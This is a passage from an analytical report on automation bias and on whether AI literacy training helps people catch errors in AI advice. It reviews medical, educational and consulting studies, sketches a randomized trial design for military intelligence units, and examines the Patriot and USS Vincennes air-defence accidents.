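The trial measured only the loss among trained physicians, which was 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it gave no protection, and if they would have lost 8, it made the loss worse, perhaps by making physicians keener to consult the chatbot. The trial therefore doesn't show that the course was useless, but it does show that a commander can't assume his people are safe because they have taken a course.

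The trial also leaves some doubt about how much of the fall was due to automation bias. The comparison group had good advice in all six cases, but the other group had it in only three. A physician in the second group who rejected every error would still have lacked good advice in three cases, and could have scored lower for that reason alone.

The same team's other trial suggests that this help improves performance substantially. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians, all trained in AI, used conventional resources with or without a language model. The 58 who finished scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

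If bad advice merely left physicians where they would have been with no model, they would lose 27.5 points in half the cases, and the average would fall by nearly 14 points. Qazi and colleagues found almost exactly that fall, so it need not have come from physicians accepting wrong diagnoses. The match may be a coincidence, since physicians with good advice scored 84.9% in one trial and 71.4% in the other, so conditions clearly differed. A third group working without the chatbot would have shown how much of the fall came from physicians being misled and how much from missing out on help.

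The trial of 60 also found that the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Trained users gained a great deal from the tool but did not get its full benefit, presumably because they sometimes overrode good answers or wrote poor prompts.

The training may not explain the gain in the Pakistani trial. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had run a similar trial on 50 physicians that did not include an AI course. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that median scores in that trial were 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference that was not significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* therefore suggests that the benefits may be stronger when physicians also get AI literacy training. But the Pakistani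 physicians scored only 42.6% without the model, so they had far more room to improve, with or without a course.

Other medical studies also lack an untrained comparison group. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups gave the chatbot higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy did not change. This suggests students could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not reliably whether the change was an improvement. Because every student heard the lecture, we don't know whether more would have got worse without it. A later trial by Qazi's team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral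 Nudges*, again recruited only AI-trained physicians, to test a nudge.

### A few minutes of reading

Some researchers have compared people who had a lesson with people who didn't, in some cases before ChatGPT existed. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied machine learning lessons for non-specialists in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. In a separate 2021 experiment, they found that a short text warning that a model does worse on data unlike its training data significantly reduced over-reliance, according to Puppart and Aru (2025) in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

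Their own experiment was less encouraging. They randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

Straight afterwards, they worked on eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT, and four of those answers were wrong. They could accept ChatGPT's answer or choose another.

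| | Longer text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the second difference is statistically significant. The first is very uncertain because the experiment had only 36 students. By a rough calculation, the longer text could have lowered the rate at which students adopted wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by 13. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, but it did find a harm. If anything, the longer text made students more suspicious and worse at telling good advice from bad. Their d′, which measures that ability, was about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the other students, based on group averages.

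Across both groups, students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but found the right answer only 22 of those times, which is not much better than guessing. An analyst who correctly doubts an automated system's label for a vehicle has the same problem if she can't identify the vehicle herself.

Students who read the text may have learned mainly the less useful part of it. They felt significantly better informed than the other students about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who read the text in under 30 seconds. That is sensible when testing whether the content works, but a compulsory military course will have many such readers.

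### Longer lessons, and lessons in prompting

A practical workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* had better results. Pupils at a French school, mostly aged 13 to 15, spent two hours learning how language models work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tested it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot on six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They accepted good prompts nearly as often as the others (74.4%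 versus 79.2%), and their final answers were modestly better.

This looks more like discernment than general suspicion, though the workshop's effect was not significantly larger for poor prompts than for good ones. Classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable rather than at random, which weakens the comparison. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less diligent than average, excluding them made the workshop look more effective than it was.

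For oversight, the workshop's main limitation is that pupils practised rejecting vague prompts rather than false answers. It did not teach them to check facts against outside sources, which the sergeant failed to do when he forwarded the false line about the bridge.

Teaching people to get more out of AI may even do harm. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, or with the same GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

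About half the consultants developed and marketed a new shoe, which GPT-4 was good at. The prompting lesson helped a little on this task. Graders gave the work an average of 5.86 out of 10 with GPT-4 and the lesson, 5.68 with GPT-4 alone and 4.38 without AI.

The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers designed the task so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to get the answer wrong without guidance.

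| Brand task | Correct recommendation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and the prompting lesson | 60% | 26 minutes |

The 11-point gap between the last two groups is not quite significant (p = 0.08), so the lesson may have made no difference to accuracy. But consultants who had the lesson finished significantly sooner, as would be expected if it made them more willing to accept GPT-4's output. Graders who did not know the right answer found recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A planning officer would be unwise to assume that a trained subordinate's recommendation has been checked just because it is well argued.

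Current models are far more capable, so this trap might not work on them. The result still matters for armed forces because a course that mainly promotes adoption is more like the prompting lesson than the French workshop.

A course can also raise scores on an AI literacy scale without helping people notice when AI is influencing them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model being trained scored higher than a control group on AI literacy overall, and especially on data literacy. Their scores on recognising persuasion or influence by AI were not statistically significantly higher.

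An average can also hide opposite effects. *Knowing About Knowing* tested a tutorial about people's own competence rather than about AI. It improved reliance among people who had overrated themselves and worsened it among those who had underrated themselves, with no significant effect overall. Similar training might help an overconfident analyst but lead a more cautious one to give up correct answers.

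| Study | Lesson | Delay before the test | Effect on accepting bad output | Effect on rejecting good output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, read for about four minutes | None | No significant change | Increase |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Two-hour workshop | Two days | Fewer poor prompts accepted | No significant change for good prompts |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Videos and documents on prompting | Same session | Fewer correct recommendations, not quite significant | Not measured |

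The longest delay in these studies was two days, but the Marine Corps requires its course only once in a career. None of the participants were service members.

### A trial with military units

An army could find out whether its own course works by testing it on intelligence sections that use the same detection software.

1. A random draw decides which sections take the AI course. It should assign whole sections because analysts who sit together copy one another's habits and answer to the same supervisor. If half a section took the course, the other half would soon pick up parts of it.
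2. A second set of sections spends the same number of hours practising vehicle identification, since a commander has to choose how to use those hours. A third set gets no extra training.
3. All the analysts take a test before the training and again a week after it. They watch recorded video in which most of the software's labels are right, some are wrong and some vehicles have no box. In some clips the software is off, which shows whether an analyst who reported a tanker as a launcher was misled or could not have told them apart anyway.
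4. Examiners score wrong labels accepted, right labels rejected, unmarked vehicles missed, and overall accuracy. They count everyone in the sections they drew, including people who skipped the course or clicked through it.
5. The analysts take the test again six months later, with new clips and whatever version of the software is then in use.

The trial would need to be much larger than the experiment in Estonia. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, each group needs about

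n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

people, where SD is how much individuals typically vary. Suppose the share of wrong labels that analysts accept varies by 25 percentage points, roughly as it did among the students who read the longer text, and the army wants to detect a fall of 10 points. Each group then needs 98 analysts. Analysts in the same section tend to resemble one another, however, so each one adds less new information. The usual correction multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a section and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between sections. With sections of ten and a ρ of 0.1, which is a guess, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group would need about 19 sections, and the whole trial about 570 analysts, a tiny number beside Maven's users.

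The army should also decide in advance how many extra rejections of correct labels it would tolerate for each wrong label caught. Otherwise, supporters of the course could cite whichever figure improved.

A force that intends to train everyone can still run such a trial by randomly choosing which units train first. The Marine Corps, for example, could do this with its planned intermediate and advanced courses. The other units would have to use the tools untrained until after the six-month test, which is a real drawback if the training works.

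## What can training not fix during operations?

An army could run such a trial, find that its course works, and still see trained operators make fatal mistakes. During an operation, an operator's judgment also depends on how much time she has, what her screen shows and what her orders require when she is unsure. Some of the best-documented examples are air-defence accidents from long before current AI. Investigators could compare what the machines recorded with what the crews did, although accidents don't show how often other crews made the right decision.

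### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar detects objects and its software classifies them. The crew sees the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like Patriot's. The battery fired and killed both men on board. Patriot also misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and killed the pilot, who was returning to his carrier.

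People who believe a missile is coming towards them can't wait long for more evidence. Army guidance from 2002 warned that crews would have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. At a kilometre a second, for example, a missile travels 40 kilometres in 40 seconds.

Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal. The Register (2004) reported that Britain's investigation linked the Tornado's loss to a failure of this identification equipment. It also described an inexperienced crew who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that the identification system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars, so crews often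 could not get a second opinion.

The crews' training made them less likely to question the icons. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes an assessment he and other Army researchers made after a general complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Crews practised set drills, and Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

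Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but the 30 days of fighting brought only nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Two of the 11 engagements by US crews (18%) were against friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Because aircraft so outnumbered missiles, Patriot and its crews could identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong almost one time in five when they fired. An instructor could have explained this in ten minutes and given crews a good reason to hesitate, but the explanation would not have helped them tell which icon was wrong.

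Better training could have warned crews about the known misclassifications and let them practise on confusing cases, but it could not have repaired the Tornado's equipment, connected an isolated battery to other radars or given anyone more time. Hawley also cautions against blaming the operators too much, as they had largely done what the Army trained them to do.

### Trust as a standing order

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two US air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. They have similar functions, and either can fire without human input if its operators choose that setting. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy nevertheless taught their people to treat them very differently.

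| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected practice | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help identify each aircraft, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Set drills and trust in the software | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment may malfunction |
| Accident | Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 | An Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 |
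| Human error | Accepting a wrong classification | Misreporting correct readings |

In automatic engagement mode, Patriot fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out threats, but a person has to order the shot. At least one of the 2003 errors happened in semi-automatic mode, when a person confirmed the wrong classification. Requiring human approval for every shot did not save the aircraft, because the crew had learned to approve what the software recommended.

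The comparison shows how an organisation can make reliance on automation routine, but it doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer. It rests on a handful of accidents in different wars, and the Navy's accident killed far more people. The 1991 manual appeared three years after that accident, so it is weak evidence of how the crew had trained. Its advice is also less cautious than it sounds. Under its rules, if time is short and the right identification signal doesn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who was properly sceptical of the equipment could still shoot down an airliner by following this rule.

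### What the Vincennes crew saw

The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing some 290 people. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's Aegis system tracked the plane and recorded its signals but could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to work out what it was. Writers often cite the shootdown as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis identified the plane as civilian, which the investigation contradicts.

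| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude in the last minute or so | Rising from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet | Falling, to 7,800 feet in some accounts |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing, to about 445 knots in one account |
| Transponder signal | Only a code of the kind airliners send | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 |

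Military aircraft can send the same type of code as the airliner, and Iranian ones had done so, so the code did not prove that the plane was civilian. The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but a separate device for reading codes stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds and seems to have picked up a military plane on the ground. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the flight schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the airliner was late.

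The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The ship's large screens couldn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small panel of numbers at their own consoles. Investigators thought the man who reported the descent might have confused altitude with range, which was falling as the plane came closer. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The captain's air-warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on his own panel, but he passed the report on because he trusted his colleagues.

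The crew had very little time. The flight lasted seven minutes, and the captain knew of a possible threat for about four of them. He made his final decision in less than a minute. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks.

No machine advised the crew that the plane was civilian, so they had no such advice to reject. They gave too much weight to one stray electronic signal and too little to the altitude readings, and they believed one another. Their mistakes don't fit neatly under either automation bias or algorithm aversion. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

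Other senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the crew had already labelled the plane "unidentified assumed hostile". While that label stood, he said, the captain had to treat the plane much like an F-14. If Crowe was right, the default label did more harm than anyone's misreading. These officers were judging their own forces, and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran.

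The ship had the Navy's highest readiness rating, and in May its crew had practised distinguishing attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. But a hurried deployment had made them miss two other exercises, and one officer in the air-defence team was inexperienced. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw the plane at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. But it wasn't flying towards his ship, and he wasn't in a gunfight. The two crews might have decided differently if they had changed places.

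The U.S. Department of Defense investigation recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to keep the code reader pointed at the selected aircraft. It also recommended exercises in which some approaching drones behave like airliners. The equipment changes would help even a frightened crew that had forgotten its training, and the exercises would help crews deal with ambiguous aircraft that no display could identify.

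### Tempo in the Iran campaign

Time pressure is also the main worry about the 2026 campaign in Iran, where US forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In an essay republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer, says people make the final decisions when using decision-support systems such as Maven and Claude, and the Pentagon says the same.

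This is evidence that people were involved, but it doesn't show how many people looked at each target, how long they spent, what they could see or how many targets they rejected. The number of strikes doesn't show this either. Planners may have checked some targets months before the war and others within minutes.

Even a very short review would not prove automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term applies only when contrary evidence is available and people could reasonably use it. If officers have no time to check, they say, the fault lies in how the organisation uses the system. They apply this argument to the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. Lindsay similarly thinks lax Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more there than automation bias.

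The distinction affects what an army should do. An officer who has half an hour and spends it on something else may need training or closer supervision. An officer who has 20 seconds needs fewer targets or more colleagues. The number of reviewers needed for one day is

reviewers = targets × hours per review ÷ hours each person works

If a proper review takes one person two hours (an invented figure), reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift requires about 167 reviewers. Twenty reviewers could handle only 120, however well trained they were. A commander who takes review seriously could limit strikes to the number that reviewers can check, but would have to accept that some real targets might escape.

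A strike on the wrong target can have causes other than automation bias. Lindsay writes that a Tomahawk missile appears to have hit a girls' school beside an Iranian naval base, killing about 175 people, and that an intelligence failure could explain it. For instance, if an old map showed the school as part of the base, careful officers could have made the same mistake without AI.

### Cues on the screen

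Software could help reviewers decide what to check when they can't check everything. The Pakistani team that studied AI-trained physicians tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They randomly divided 72 physicians into two groups. All 72 had received at least ten hours of instruction in using language models, including hands-on practice.

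The physicians worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations
- an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour, based on the average of three language models from different families

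The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the true benefit could range from trivial to large. In the team's earlier trial, errors in the advice lowered scores by 14 points among physicians with 20 hours of training. That trial used an older version of ChatGPT, so comparing the two results can't show how much of that loss the cues would have recovered.

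The trial also doesn't establish why the cues helped. Physicians received both together, so either one may account for most of the improvement. The traffic light may have made physicians more attentive or simply given them a useful second opinion. An overall score doesn't show whether they rejected more bad advice, used more good advice or both.

Such a cue could help the drone analyst choose which labels to check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her software gets 20 of 100 labels wrong, and a second system marks 15 of those 20 in red, along with 8 of the 80 correct labels. If she has time to check 23 labels and picks them at random, she will examine four or five wrong ones on average. If she checks the 23 red ones, she will examine 15.

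She would probably pay less attention to the other 77 labels, five of which are wrong. That is worthwhile on an ordinary day, but a clever decoy might fool both systems, and the wrong label would then get a green light. The unit should therefore test whether the two systems make the same mistakes, and the analyst should still check some of the green labels.

More detail about a recommendation may also help. In the Israeli experiments, it removed soldiers' preference for human advice, although that doesn't show they made better decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues go further and propose adding "friction" through tools that prompt users to reflect on a recommendation or give them reasons to doubt it. This might suit the sergeant with his chatbot summary, but a Patriot crew with 40 seconds might not have time for it unless the designers reserved it for the few cases where the evidence conflicts.

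### People with a duty to object

A commander can assign someone on each shift to argue against the system's recommendation and ask what evidence would prove it wrong, instead of relying on software to prompt doubts.

The Vincennes case shows why an assigned challenger needs some authority. One officer stood up and said that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the team went on treating it as a fighter. A challenger with the right to demand one specific check before the captain turned the firing key, such as two altitude readings ten seconds apart, would probably have exposed the false report of a descent. The plane might still have been shot down, if Crowe was right that altitude would not have been decisive.

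Adding a second person does not always prevent errors, as Skitka's cockpit experiment with busy pairs of students showed. On the Vincennes, several people supported the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending, perhaps because they had heard one another. Anyone assigned to challenge the team should therefore look at the evidence before hearing its conclusion and have no competing task. This requires a trained person on every shift, so it makes more sense for lethal decisions than for memos.

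CSET recommends several measures that would work between operations. Besides examining individual operators, it wants armed forces to certify units regularly and share data on their performance with testers and data scientists. It also wants commanders to decide in advance when, where and in what circumstances a system may be used. Finally, it recommends that each unit have a responsible-AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who would pass on new information, promote AI literacy, report incidents, and keep records of system flaws and user mistakes.

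The Patriot case is a good argument for such records, because testers knew about the misclassifications and the crews did not. A responsible-AI officer could have told the crews, but would also need some authority to act. Hawley writes that if users did hear about Patriot's problems, they took little effective action. A warning from the officer might have had no more effect, but the power to suspend automatic engagement until the battery had a working procedure might have changed what happened.

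An analyst might pass an individual exam and then join a section where nobody questions a label. Unit certification would also reveal this problem, because it tests the whole section together, but it would take more people away from their work.

### Design or training?

People who prioritise design over training can point out that even highly skilled operators fail when equipment misleads them. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. They also cite evidence that people over-rely more on aids that recommend a specific action than on aids that only help them analyse the situation. Designers can change the type of aid for all users at once, instead of relying on instructors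 to persuade each user to resist its recommendations.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is another example. Ice produced inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the plane. According to Kahn and colleagues, a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the crew to understand what was happening.

Sometimes the best design keeps people's hands off the controls. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that during a catapult launch from a carrier, Navy F/A-18 pilots must watch the computer fly without holding the control stick, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. She argues that simply putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. But a catapult launch is far more predictable than a battlefield, so this example offers little support for letting software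 choose targets.

Supporters of training can reply that design aids work only if people understand and use them. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts through a software update. The company provided written notes but required no training, and regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Drivers differ from soldiers, and the investigation doesn't prove that the update failed. But an analyst who doesn't know what a red light means, or who sees so many that she stops noticing them, could ignore it too.

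The Flight 447 crash supports both sides of the argument. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills by giving them fewer chances to handle difficult situations. The nudge trial doesn't settle the argument either, because it tested cues only on people who already had training.

When investigators know that an error was caused by a display or default setting, correcting that equipment should usually come before another course, because the correction will still be there when the operator is tired or frightened. Operators then need practice with the new equipment, including its failures. Similarly, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control and said this would require changes to the software, displays and training.

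### What operational records can show

It is unclear whether any armed force has published error or misuse rates for its operators before and after training. The Patriot assessments give a rate for one war, two wrongful engagements out of 11, from before the reforms they recommended.

The numbers are so small that a later rate might not show whether anything had improved. Two out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Even if the true rate were still 18%, a second war with 11 engagements would have about a one-in-nine chance of producing no friendly-fire shootings. An army could then easily credit its new course for what was only good luck. If it had also changed the software, it couldn't tell which change had helped.

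Routine decisions would provide far more data than shootings. A unit could record what the software recommended, what evidence was on the screen, how long the operator took, what she decided and, if known, what the object was. The unit would also have to record recommendations she rejected and objects the software missed, or it would find only some kinds of error. Many outcomes would remain unknown, but the unit could partly compensate by planting errors.

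If the records show that trained analysts stop catching errors late in a shift, the commander should shorten the shift before ordering another course.
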